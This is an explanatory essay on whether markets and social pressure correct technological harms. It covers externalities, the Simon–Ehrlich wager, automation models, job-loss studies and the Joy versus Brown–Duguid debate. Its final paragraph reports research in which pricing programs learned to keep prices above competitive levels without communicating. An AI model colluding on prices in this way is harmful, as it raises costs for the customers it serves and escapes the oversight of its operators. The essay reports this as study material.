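# Do markets and social pressure reliably steer technologies toward good outcomes?

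## What it means for markets and society to steer a technology

Economists and historians of technology have long asked whether markets and social pressure steer technologies toward good outcomes. A new machine or chemical often harms people as well as helping them, and the harm often shrinks later as customers leave, insurers raise premiums, newspapers investigate, victims sue and voters get angry. Self-correction means that scattered reactions like these reduce a technology's harms without a plan made in advance. Some writers would rely mainly on self-correction. Others think it is too weak, too late or aimed at the wrong target, and want precautions in place before anyone gets hurt.

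AI has made the question pressing. On 13 July 2026, economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released a statement warning that AI might change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They called for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names the organisers as Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported on 15 July that nearly 2,000 people had signed, including Paul Krugman from the left and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen from the right.

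The economist Noah Smith refused to sign, arguing in Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* that nobody can tell whether a new technology will replace workers or help them. He said officials who tried to steer it would reward and punish more or less at random, and that it might be best to do nothing on the economic front.

### Costs that fall on someone else

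An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide. Arthur Cecil Pigou developed the idea in the early twentieth century in *The Economics of Welfare*. He compared what an investor gains from putting a little more money into an activity (the private net product) with what society as a whole gains (the social net product). Self-interest tends to even out private returns across industries, because money moves to wherever it earns most, but it doesn't even out social returns where the two differ. One of his examples was factory smoke, which damaged buildings and vegetables and raised the town's bills for washing and artificial light, while the factory owner paid for none of this. Externalities can also be good. Pigou thought scientific research was the most important example, because discoverers can rarely charge everyone who later benefits.

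He also saw why bargaining between buyer and seller will not settle such cases. A landlord and a tenant can rewrite a lease that gives the tenant no reason to look after the land. But if a factory and its customers rewrite their contracts, the neighbours will still breathe the smoke, because they are not a party to those contracts. Market pressure therefore depends on who gets hurt. Customers who know that a product injures them will pay less for it or stop buying it, but people who are harmed without being customers cannot put that pressure on the seller.

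*Market forces* are prices, profits, customer choice, hiring, investment and insurance. *Social forces* are protest, the press, professional norms, pressure from employees, courts and politics. *Liability* is a legal duty, enforced by courts, to pay for harm after it has occurred. Pigou mentions an early version in Britain's National Insurance Act, which allowed the extra cost of an exceptionally high sickness rate in a district to fall on an employer or water company whose neglect had caused it. A *safeguard*, such as testing, licensing, monitoring or a limit on deployment, is put in place before harm occurs.

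The *direction of innovation* is the choice of which technologies to develop, as distinct from how much innovation there is. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, gives the example of the chemists Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch, whose advances led to both synthetic fertiliser and the large-scale production of more powerful explosives. Few people would value the two equally, but a measure of total research effort would not distinguish them.

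### A product that does 150 of harm

Suppose a product does $150 of harm to outsiders, and the firm that makes it could prevent all of that harm by spending $60. Society would gain a net $90 from the fix. But if the firm cares only about profit, it will make the fix only if it would otherwise expect to pay for at least $60 of the harm itself, which is 40% of the total.

| If the firm leaves the product alone | It expects to lose | Does it make the fix? |
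|---|---|---|
| Nobody traces the harm to the firm | 0 | No |
| Half of the victims sue and win, and each recovers half of the loss | 37.5 | No |
| Lawsuits, lost sales and departing staff together return 40% of the harm | 60 | Just |
| A court makes it pay in full, at once | 150 | Yes |
| A court makes it pay in full after ten years, and the firm discounts the future at 10% a year | about 58 | No |
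| A court makes it pay in full, but the firm owns only 50 | 50 | No |

The outcome therefore depends on how much of the harm the firm has to pay for. A firm need not be wicked or stupid to act as this one does. In the last two rows, the law is as strict as it could be and the firm still does nothing, in one case because the bill comes late and in the other because the firm cannot pay it.

Pigou's remedy was a tax on activities whose private return exceeds their social return. A tax of 150 on the harm would bring about the fix. A product whose fix cost 200 would stay unfixed, which is the right result if total cost is the only concern, because the fix would cost more than the harm. Such a tax works through prices, but it is not self-correction, because government has to choose it and set the rate. Economists recommend it where they can estimate the social cost reasonably well, according to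 Tony Ditta's summary of a conversation at Harvard between the economists Daron Acemoglu and Dani Rodrik. Acemoglu added that a marginal adjustment is sometimes not enough and the right response is a strict rule. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes corrective taxes as widely used but limited in scope and hard to implement.

With frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, the hard part is estimating the social cost. A September 2026 comment in The National contrasts them with Pigou's factory, where anyone could see the smoke, find the chimney and eventually put a figure on the damage. The full social cost of an AI system may stay unknown until after its release. It is also unclear whether the company that built the model, the one that deployed it or the person who used it should pay.

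### Direction, strength and timing

"Markets and society reliably steer technology" sounds like one claim, but it contains three, and each can fail while the other two hold.

Pressure also has to favor reducing harm over hiding it. In the earlier example, if half of the harm would return to the firm, doing nothing would cost it 75, so it would do better to pay 60 for the fix. But if it could spend 20 on hiding the evidence and so cut the returning share to a tenth, its total cost would be 20 plus 15, or 35. A firm that cares only about profit would then hide the evidence. The pressure would be strong enough to change what the firm does, but it would reward concealment instead of the fix.

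The pressure also has to be strong enough, which is the point of the 40%. A boycott that costs the firm 30 will change nothing by itself, even if it is sincere, well aimed and widely reported.

Correction also has to come before the damage is permanent. Suppose the harm is 15 a year for ten years. If the firm makes the fix after four years, it still prevents 90 of harm for 60. After seven years, only 45 of harm remains and the fix is no longer worth making. If the whole 150 falls in the first year, a later correction recovers none of it. Harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it at an acceptable cost. The possibility of such harm is one reason economists put a value on keeping a choice open until more is known (quasi-option value).

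Many people who are concerned about AI worry most about timing. Korinek, quoted in *Top Economists, AI Leaders Warn of Rapid Economic Upheaval*, said that societies had decades to adjust to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years for AI. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) argues that existing social and economic systems are already failing to make AI serve the public, and that it is unclear whether people will change them in time. These are forecasts and judgments rather than measurements, but the worry has some theoretical support. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025), a paper on AI in schools, cites work by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman for the finding that when many separate actors adopt a transformative technology whose risks carry no price, they tend to adopt it too fast.

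"Reliably" is a claim about the bad cases, so a good average does not establish it. In a hypothetical set of a hundred technologies, ninety-nine each threaten 150 units of harm, and pressure corrects them all. The last threatens 100,000 units, and pressure misses it. The success rate is 99%, yet pressure has prevented 14,850 units of harm and let 100,000 through. Someone who says that society usually copes and someone who says that society cannot count on coping may both be right about these cases. A long list of past corrections is good evidence for the first claim, but it is evidence against the second only if it includes cases as fast, as large and as hard to reverse as the one at issue.

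### What counts as a social force

A fair amount of the disagreement is about the meaning of words. *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) lists the forces that slowed nuclear power to a crawl. They include the environmental movement, protesters, concerned scientists and worried neighbours, as well as government regulators and antiproliferation treaties.

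But reactor licensing and treaties against the spread of weapons are safeguards in the ordinary sense of the word. If both count as social forces, self-correction already includes the safeguards it is said to make unnecessary. One person can then say that society tamed nuclear power and that AI therefore needs no special rules, and another can reply that special rules did much of the taming, without the two disagreeing about any event. Brown and Duguid credited "planned, collective action" with heading off troubles that people could see coming, such as the Y2K computer bug, and did not conclude that rules are unnecessary.

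Other authors use different categories. Acemoglu uses "social forces" for fashions among researchers, such as the ambition to build algorithms that match human performance, which can pull effort toward automation and away from tools that help workers. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, treat social norms, laws, markets and architecture (the way a system is built) as four separate kinds of regulation, which makes it easier to see which of them was responsible for the outcome in a given case.

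The definition above counts courts and politics as social forces but excludes safeguards. When residents campaign against a smoky factory and force it to clean up, that is self-correction. If their campaign leads to a law requiring new factories to get a permit before opening, the permit is a safeguard, even though protest produced it. An argument that counts the permit as a social force therefore provides evidence for pressure combined with safeguards, not for pressure alone.

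### Good for whom

People also disagree about what a good outcome is. Korinek and Balwit describe several standards. A utilitarian adds up everyone's wellbeing with equal weight, which in a simplified version means total consumption, regardless of who consumes. A Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, judges an outcome by how the worst-off person fares. Someone who starts from rights holds that people have certain entitlements, such as privacy, even when overriding them would raise the total. Take the product again, but suppose the fix costs 200 instead of 60. A utilitarian would say the firm should leave the harm unfixed, because the fix costs more than the 150 of harm it prevents. For someone concerned with distribution, the answer depends on who suffers the harm and whether they were already poor. For someone who starts from rights, the firm may not be entitled to inflict the harm,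 however much the fix costs.

Job losses illustrate the difference. Pigou thought it was a mistake to count the losses that a better method inflicts on established producers as a social cost, as when railways took business from canals. Buyers gain whatever those producers lose through lower prices. This is right about the total, but it doesn't help someone whose wages fall, and Korinek and Balwit include falling wages among the effects that society may want to weigh. How much society should shape technology to protect people from such losses depends on what else it can do for them. In the model in *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026), steering is worth more where social safety nets work badly. As machines reduce the value of labour, the benefit of steering rises up to a point, then falls, and the best policy shifts toward redistribution.

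A vote can't settle which standard is right. Condorcet observed in 1785 that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that, under a few conditions, most of which seem harmless, no method short of dictatorship can always turn individual rankings into a complete and consistent social ranking. Korinek and Balwit conclude that society has only a partial ranking. Nearly everyone agrees that saving lives is good, but on much else there is no social preference to follow.

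"Good" here means total welfare, counted mostly in lives and health, when the subject is exploding boilers, leaded petrol or damage to the ozone layer. It means both total welfare and how it is distributed when the subject is automation and wages, and it means rights when the subject is surveillance and discrimination. An irreversible catastrophe would be bad by all three standards.

### Four positions

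The first position is that policy should help the people who lose out from a new technology but leave its course to markets, because prices and competition adapt to it better than officials can predict its effects. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* argues for this position. AEI's *The Mirage of Pro-Worker AI via Public Policy* predicts that higher productivity will eventually raise wages.

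Brown and Duguid represent a second view, in which society shapes and redirects technologies through its movements, courts, professions and governments. Such technologies can look unstoppable to anyone who considers only the technology.

Acemoglu argues that markets are the best place to experiment and innovate, but that they can systematically push innovation in the wrong direction. He therefore thinks governments should correct the incentives.

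The last position is that safeguards should be in place before harm is visible, above all where the harm might be permanent. It draws on a well-known warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, who feared in *Why the future doesn't need us* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could endanger the human species.

These positions do not divide neatly by political party. The Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* (2026) is a conservative essay against leaving AI to the market. One person can also hold different positions on different issues. Smith would let the labour market look after itself, but he calls AI a very severe security threat and wants action on that.

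## The case that markets correct technologies by themselves

Economists who would leave technology to markets usually begin with how little anyone knows. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the facts a central planner would need never exist in one place. He granted that a panel of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but much of economic life depends on what he called the circumstances of time and place, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Only the people on the spot know these things, and little of their knowledge reaches a central office because statisticians have to lump unlike things together to count them.

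Hayek argued that prices let people coordinate without knowing why supply or demand has changed. In his example, tin becomes scarcer because a mine closes or somebody discovers a profitable new use for the metal. Either way, the price rises, which gives everyone who buys tin a reason to use less. Some manufacturers switch to substitutes, which then become more expensive, so the people who buy those use less too. Hardly any of them know why tin has become scarce, and they don't need to. Hayek did not claim that the result would be perfect, but he thought it a marvel that tens of thousands of people would "move in the right direction" without an order from anyone.

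He was arguing against the central planning of a whole economy, which is much broader than a rule about one technology, but his argument also applies to some harmful technologies. If a technology does harm by using up something that somebody owns, the price of that thing will rise as it gets scarcer, and people will use less of it before any official has noticed. Pigou's example of factory smoke is different because clean air had no price that could rise.

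### Scarcity and invention

Hayek's tin users mostly adjust with techniques they already have. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks argued that when one input becomes more expensive relative to the others, people also look for inventions that use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. Expensive labour should lead to labour-saving machines, and expensive fuel should lead to engines that burn less. If Hicks was right, prices influence the direction of innovation as well as the use of existing techniques.

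W. E. G. Salter, an Australian economist, pointed out in 1960 that a firm wants to reduce its total costs, and a dollar saved on wages is worth exactly as much as a dollar saved on fuel. So it isn't obvious why inventors would focus on an input because its price has gone up. One answer is that the higher price increases the savings from using less of it. If fuel is 10% of a firm's costs, an engine that burns a fifth less saves the firm 2%. If fuel rises to 30% of costs, the same engine saves 6%. This works only if firms can't easily switch to something else in the meantime, which is often true of fuel. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), David Popp studied American patents and found that energy-saving inventions increased after energy prices did, with more than half of the response coming within about five years.

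Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, based a general optimism about natural resources on this mechanism. Human Progress' *Luck or Insight* describes his view that people respond to a price spike by consuming less, searching for new supplies, inventing substitutes and recycling. Simon went further than Hicks by predicting that these responses would leave the price lower than before the spike. That prediction doesn't follow from the rest of his view, because a shortage gives people a reason to look for a substitute but doesn't guarantee that they will find a cheap one. Simon based the prediction on history and was willing to bet on it.

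### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968), expected population growth to make resources scarcer and more expensive. In 1980 Simon invited him to choose any raw materials and any period longer than a year. With the help of John Harte and John Holdren, Ehrlich chose a $1,000 basket of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years. If the basket's inflation-adjusted price rose, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference, and if it fell, Ehrlich would pay Simon. *Better lucky than good*, a later paper in financial economics, treats the bet as if Simon had sold the basket short, since he could win no more than its original value but his possible losses had no limit.

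He won. The real price of the basket fell by 36%, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent him a cheque for $576.07. (The cheque came to more than $360 because the two men settled in 1990 dollars, and consumer prices had risen by more than half since 1980.)

The reasons for the fall were mixed. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet*, copper became cheaper because the industry found a new way to extract it, which is the kind of innovation Simon had predicted. The fall in tin had little to do with human ingenuity. Its price dropped sharply after 1985, when an international cartel that had been propping it up ran out of money.

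Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, replayed Simon and Ehrlich's bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets, with an average return of 12.8%. He would also have won 59.5% of the bets lasting 25 years. Simon happened to bet during one of the fifteen worst decades for Ehrlich's side, and Ehrlich's best decade would have been the one that ended in 2008.

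The percentages look more precise than they are, because ninety-nine overlapping periods contain only about eleven separate decades and a single boom or slump affects many bets at once. But Kiel and colleagues are surely right that one win over ten years is poor evidence of a law.

Human Progress, a website sympathetic to Simon, answered them by pricing the metals in hours of blue-collar work instead of inflation-adjusted dollars. On that measure Simon wins 54.2% of 110 bets, or 69.9% if one leaves out the years in which the United States was at war. The original contract did contain a war clause, but leaving out the War on Terror probably removes much of the commodity boom of the 2000s, when Ehrlich would have done best. A metal also becomes cheaper in hours of work whenever wages grow faster than its price, even if the metal is getting scarcer. The measure is reasonable for judging whether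 people are better off, but it doesn't clearly show whether scarcity led people to find substitutes, because it also reflects everything else that raised wages.

Production quantities support Simon better than prices do. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data found that each man would have won about half of the decades since 1900. But in a passage quoted in Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon Ehrlich Bet*, she noted that the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel each year as it did in 1900, at prices that have hardly changed. Supply kept up with an enormous increase in demand, though Simon's stronger prediction required it to grow faster than demand, which it did not clearly do. Kirchner found in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* that only copper and nickel were cheaper in real terms in 2024 than in 1900.

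In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new ten-year bet on environmental conditions and human health, with indicators that included global temperature and the carbon dioxide in the air. Simon, who wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, turned it down. In *Care to Wager Again?*, Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak conclude that the first decade favoured Ehrlich and Schneider on the indicators that could be measured, but that Simon would have largely won on the direct measures he preferred.

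So each man tended to be right about the things he chose to measure. Copper has owners who gain by finding more of it and customers who gain by using less. In 1995 almost nobody paid to emit carbon dioxide, so its buildup did not trigger the responses Simon listed. People can live longer and more comfortably while an unpriced harm builds up, at least for a time. The record of metal prices is good evidence that markets cope with scarcity of goods that have a price, but it offers very little guidance on unpriced harms.

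### Letting people try things

Nobody can price a technology's future uses either. The economics and policy writer Adam Thierer turned this into a rule for governments in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014): people should be free by default to experiment with new technologies and business models, and society can deal with problems if they appear. Under this rule, anyone who wants to stop an experiment in advance has to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm.

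Thierer's main argument is that people learn by trial and error, so a regulator who demands proof of safety before the trial prevents the learning that might have supplied it. Because people can imagine a worst case for almost anything, a policy built on worst cases would also block good inventions along with bad ones, and nobody could measure the benefits lost. He also expects people to adapt. Portable cameras caused alarm about privacy in the 1890s, and etiquette and the courts gradually adjusted to them. Thierer therefore relies on norms and lawsuits for much of the correction, not on prices alone. He accepts precaution where harm is highly probable, immediate and catastrophic or irreversible. The dispute about AI is partly over whether it belongs in that exception, and how probable a catastrophe has to be to qualify.

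In an essay, the Economic Innovation Group applies the argument from ignorance to AI and work. It cites Theodore Maiman, the inventor of the laser, who described it in 1964 as "a solution seeking a problem". Lasers now read bar codes, carry telephone calls and cut tissue in surgery. If the inventor could not foresee these uses, an official deciding in 1964 whether to encourage lasers would have had little chance of foreseeing them.

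Some economists want to discourage so-so technologies, which replace workers without raising productivity much. Automation usually saves a firm money, which it can use to expand, pay its remaining staff more or cut prices, and the extra spending creates work elsewhere. A self-checkout kiosk saves a shop little because customers now do the scanning, so it may create very little work elsewhere. The Economic Innovation Group accepts the concept but doubts that anyone can apply it in time. An official would have to predict whether people will use an AI tool to help with a task or to take it over. The official would then have to estimate the effect on productivity, which economists struggle to measure even afterwards, and trace the resulting jobs, which may appear at a supplier or customer in another industry. A tool that is unimpressive today may also be a component of something much better.

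The essay also warns that a few large AI companies could shape the rules to keep smaller rivals out. They know far more about the technology than their regulators do, and a vague goal such as favouring good automation would give them plenty of room to do this.

This is a serious argument, but it works better against officials who would pick individual products than against policies that need no such forecast. Governments can use taxes to change the relative cost of labour and machines for every firm, and let firms decide what to build. A company choosing between two AI products also doesn't know their distant effects any better than an official does. The defence of markets therefore has to be that many companies try different things and the ones that fail close. That is reasonable when investors bear the loss, but when the loss falls on someone else, the company that caused it may stay open.

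Marc Hyden later went further than Thierer, arguing in R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* in September 2026 that AI companies "can and should feel free to self-regulate". He pointed out that they already employ safety experts and have caught foreign adversaries trying to use their models to build weapons, and he feared that harsh American rules would give China the lead. These are reasons to trust particular firms or fear particular laws, but they do not identify a mechanism that would correct a careless firm, which Hayek and Simon tried to supply.

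### A brake inside automation

The most exact account of how markets could correct a technology by themselves concerns jobs, and it comes from two economists who are not especially confident in it. In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) asked whether automation could make labour redundant or whether something in the economy would stop it.

They treat production as a list of tasks, ordered from older and simpler to newer and more complex. Suppose a worker completes γ(i) units of task i in an hour, and renting a machine to do one unit costs R. If the hourly wage is W, the worker costs W/γ(i) per unit. Once a machine for the task has been invented, a firm will use it if R is less than W/γ(i). Because γ(i) is larger for newer tasks, workers keep their greatest advantage over machines in the most complex tasks.

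In this model, inventors can either automate a task, which moves it from workers to machines, or create a new, more complex version of a task. At first only people can do the new version, which replaces an old one at the simple end of the range.

Automation affects wages in two opposite ways. It takes tasks away from workers, which reduces demand for their labour. It also makes production cheaper, so people buy more, which raises demand for workers in the remaining tasks. With a so-so technology, which is only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces, the saving is small, so the loss of tasks dominates and wages fall. New tasks for workers also raise demand for labour.

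Inventors' interest in profit slows automation. When automation makes labour cheaper, replacing the next worker saves less, and inventing a new task that employs people becomes more profitable. Suppose, for example, that a machine costs 20 an hour to run, and inventing it costs the equivalent of 3 for each hour of use. A new task produces 30 an hour with one worker, and inventing it costs the equivalent of 7 an hour.

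| Hourly wage | Profit from automating a task | Profit from creating a task | Inventors turn to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | −1 | Automation |
| 23 | 0 | 0 | Either |
| 22 | −1 | 1 | New tasks |

At a wage of 24, all inventors work on automation, which pushes the wage down, and at 22 they all switch to new tasks, which pushes it back up. The wage settles at 23, where inventors have no reason to prefer one over the other, and no official has to know this number. In the full model, wages also grow over time as productivity rises and firms accumulate capital, so the balance between the tasks people do and the tasks machines do settles instead of the wage. Acemoglu and Restrepo proved that, under certain conditions, the economy moves back toward this balance after a burst of automation.

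The theorem depends heavily on its conditions. Capital must not become too cheap relative to labour in the long run, or every task will end up automated. People must also keep their advantage in new tasks, which is an assumption of the model and not a result derived from it. If machines could do each new task as cheaply as people as soon as the task was created, creating tasks would not raise the demand for labour, and the self-correction would fail. Someone who expects AI to match people at nearly all mental work will therefore reject this assumption and will not be reassured by the theorem.

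A temporary burst of automation corrects itself, but a permanent improvement in the ability to automate does not, at least not fully. Suppose the cost of running a machine in the example falls permanently from 20 to 15. Automating a task now yields the wage minus 18, and creating one still yields 23 minus the wage. These are equal at a wage of 20.5, so the economy finds a new balance, but on worse terms for workers. In the full model, employment and labour's share of income both fall. The market can therefore find a balance that most workers would dislike.

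Even a stable market may automate too much. Firms look at the wage, but the cost to society of employing someone is the value of what that person would otherwise do with the time. The wage can be higher than that value, for example when an employer pays more than the going rate to keep staff motivated. Suppose a worker earns 23 an hour, a machine that does the same work costs 22, including its invention, and the worker's next-best use of the hour is worth 16. The firm saves 1 by automating, but society spends 22 to free up an hour worth 16, and so loses 6. Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded that firms will automate beyond the efficient point when wages exceed the value of workers' alternatives. Acemoglu's later work on distorted innovation gives further reasons to expect this.

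The model also leaves out much of what makes adjustment slow. In a companion paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) added that workers may lack the skills new technologies require, which delays the recovery and reduces the productivity gain. When they allowed for different skill levels in the main model, inequality rose during transitions set off by either faster automation or new tasks.

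The market's brake on automation starts to help workers only after their pay has fallen, because inventors turn away from automation when labour becomes cheap. If wages are slow to fall, inventors have less reason to change course, and the adjustment may come as lost jobs instead.

### Two centuries of jobs and wages

The hopeful half of the model, the creation of new work, has solid support. In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller compared successive editions of the US Census Bureau's list of job titles. They estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs with titles that did not exist in 1940, such as wind turbine technician and cybersecurity analyst. A forecast made in 1940 that counted only the jobs machines would soon take would have missed most of the jobs people have now.

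But the new work did not always appear where the old work had vanished. Autor and his co-authors found that new job titles emerged in occupations where inventions complemented what workers produced, and emerged more slowly where inventions automated their tasks. From 1940 to 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. After 1980, it shifted toward well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. They also found that automation reduced demand for labour more strongly in the later period, while the effect of inventions that help workers did not grow to match. The balance therefore seems to have shifted against many workers rather than returned to where it was. The model also depends on cheaper labour causing the new work, which a count of job titles can't establish, because rising incomes and an ageing population create new jobs too.

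Britain's industrial revolution gives an idea of how long markets can take to spread the gains from new technologies. Robert Allen, an economic historian, estimated in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Workers did eventually share in the gains, but someone who started work at 12 in 1780 would have been 72 when the better period began. Gregory Clark, using different price and wage data, found larger gains for workers in the early decades, so the pause may have been milder than Allen thought.

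Allen's explanation differs from the one in the model. He argued that the new factories, cities and railways needed a great deal of capital, that profits rose to supply it, and that wages caught up once investment had. Britain is therefore evidence that a market economy can restore wage growth after a long delay, but only weak evidence that inventors did it by changing direction. Those sixty years also brought factory laws, the growth of trade unions and wider voting rights, which makes it hard to credit the recovery to market forces alone.

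Averages don't show what happens to the people who lose a particular job. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), followed people in Pennsylvania who had worked for the same firm for at least six years and then lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Five or six years later, they were still earning about 25% less than they could have expected without the layoff. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter followed American men for longer in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011). The average loss over twenty years, discounted to the time of the layoff, was 1.4 years of previous earnings if unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. Both studies cover layoffs from all causes, so they don't measure the effect of automation, but they do show that the labour market is bad at restoring the earnings of established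 workers who have to start again.

A case of pure automation fits the same pattern. The Economic Innovation Group cites research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross on the mechanical switches that replaced American telephone operators, at a time when operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for women. The market largely failed to correct the shock for existing operators. Many lost their jobs. Years later they were less likely to be working, and those who had found other jobs tended to earn less. The market did correct the shock for young women who entered the labour market afterwards. Other employers hired them, and wages did not fall much.

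### Young workers and AI

With AI, the pattern may be reversed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare workers of different ages in jobs that differ in how much of the work AI can do. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, such as software development and customer service, employment had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed workers since late 2022, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment among older workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks, and were much less visible where they use it as an aid.

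Other researchers looked for an effect of AI on work and did not find one. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI with official records of their pay and hours. Chatbot use was widespread, yet the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out effects larger than about 2%. In the same year, the Budget Lab at Yale examined the mix of occupations in the United States and saw no sign that it was changing much faster than in earlier waves of new technology.

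These results can be reconciled. Workers in their early twenties in highly exposed jobs are a small part of the labour force, so a 13% fall among them would barely move a national average. The Danish study mostly concerned people who already had jobs, and a firm can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's hours. The American finding could still have another cause. Technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and cut back when interest rates rose, and controlling for whole-firm shocks removes this effect only if the cutbacks fell evenly across ages and jobs.

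If the American finding does hold, two of its details count against a quick correction. First, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that the adjustment had come mainly through employment and hardly at all through pay. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, inventors lose interest in automation when labour gets cheaper, so unemployment among young programmers does not discourage further automation if their going rate has not fallen. Second, newcomers are the ones losing ground, whereas after the telephone switches arrived, the labour market recovered because newcomers went into other work. Today's newcomers are young enough to retrain, and most have not yet spent years on skills they can't use elsewhere, so their losses may prove smaller than those of the switchboard operators. But they need other work to go into, and a tool that can do many kinds of office work may close off several kinds of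 entry-level job at the same time.

### Who pays in the meantime

The delays in these cases vary widely. Energy inventors responded to prices within about five years, young women found other work within about a generation of the new telephone switches, and British wages took about sixty years to respond. The response was fastest where a higher price gave a firm a direct reason to invent, and slowest where the gain had to reach workers through investment, new industries and bargaining over pay.

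While a market adjusts, the losses fall on people who cannot pass them on to others. Suppose a thousand workers who each earn $40,000 a year lose their jobs to a new machine in good times. If their losses match the average that Davis and von Wachter found, they will lose 1.4 years of earnings each, or $56 million in total. If the machine also saves customers $100 million, total welfare, measured in money, rises by $44 million, and an economist who cares only about the total will call this a success for the market. In a recession the workers would lose twice as much, $112 million, and the same machine would leave society worse off. The firm would probably install it anyway, because the workers' later earnings do not appear in its accounts.

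The price system does not move any of the customers' $100 million to the thousand workers. The Economic Innovation Group doesn't claim that it does, and it wants to help displaced workers through policies that would be worth having even if AI disrupts very little. That is a sensible request, and in making it the group concedes that markets alone are not enough.

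## The case that social pressure favours good outcomes

People who lose out in a market can still protest, sue and vote, and some writers expect this pressure to correct problems that markets don't. Much of this argument goes back to April 2000, when Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published his warning about new technologies in Wired magazine.

Self-replication frightened Joy. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered virus or a robot that can copy itself may keep spreading after its makers have lost control of it. Nuclear weapons had also needed rare materials and large, guarded sites, while he expected the new technologies to need little more than knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. He thought this could happen without anyone intending it, because each advance would look sensible by itself and companies would make it for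 profit.

Joy considered technical defences and rejected them. A swarm of protective nanomachines, for example, might itself attack living things. He proposed what he called relinquishment instead, which meant giving up the most dangerous lines of research and checking that others had done the same. His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention extended to other countries. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. Joy did not want to wait for society to react, because a society that does the right thing only after trying everything else may be too late.

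John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied to Joy within weeks and expanded their reply a year later in *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001). They took the dangers seriously but rejected his claim that humanity was heading into the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". They thought he had missed the brakes because he was looking only at the technology. They argued that technology and society change each other, a process they called co-evolution, and they counted markets, protest, courts and governments among the brakes.

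They also responded to the worry about self-replication, arguing that nothing can copy itself without a suitable environment. Seaweed from an aquarium, for example, overran parts of the Mediterranean because the conditions suited it and nothing there ate it. Artificial replicators would at first be too fragile to survive outside a laboratory. People can also change the conditions that a dangerous organism needs, as they did with sanitation and hand washing. Laboratories also watch one another, which helps people trace a leak and spreads the knowledge needed to fight it.

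This is more convincing for nanomachines than for viruses, whose natural environment is the human body. In the Covid-19 pandemic people did organise, and scientists produced vaccines within a year, but the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. That toll is consistent with the view of Brown and Duguid, who accepted that new technologies might do terrible damage and denied only that the damage was likely to reach everyone.

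### Robots that could not learn

Brown and Duguid also answered that Joy was worrying about robots much too early, but this answer is now out of date. In 2000 they wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way and were still far from being able to chat like C-3PO, the talkative robot in *Star Wars*. They thought computer science was about as far as it had ever been from matching the learning, language and common sense of a five-year-old.

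Modern AI systems learn most of their abilities from data and talk fluently. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen asked people to chat for five minutes with a human and a machine and then say which was which. People picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular sort of person. Brown and Duguid had also suggested, half joking, that artificial life would remain a metaphor until machines could do things like enter a debate or engineer a cartel. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and three co-authors let simple pricing programs compete in a simulated market, and the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating with each other.

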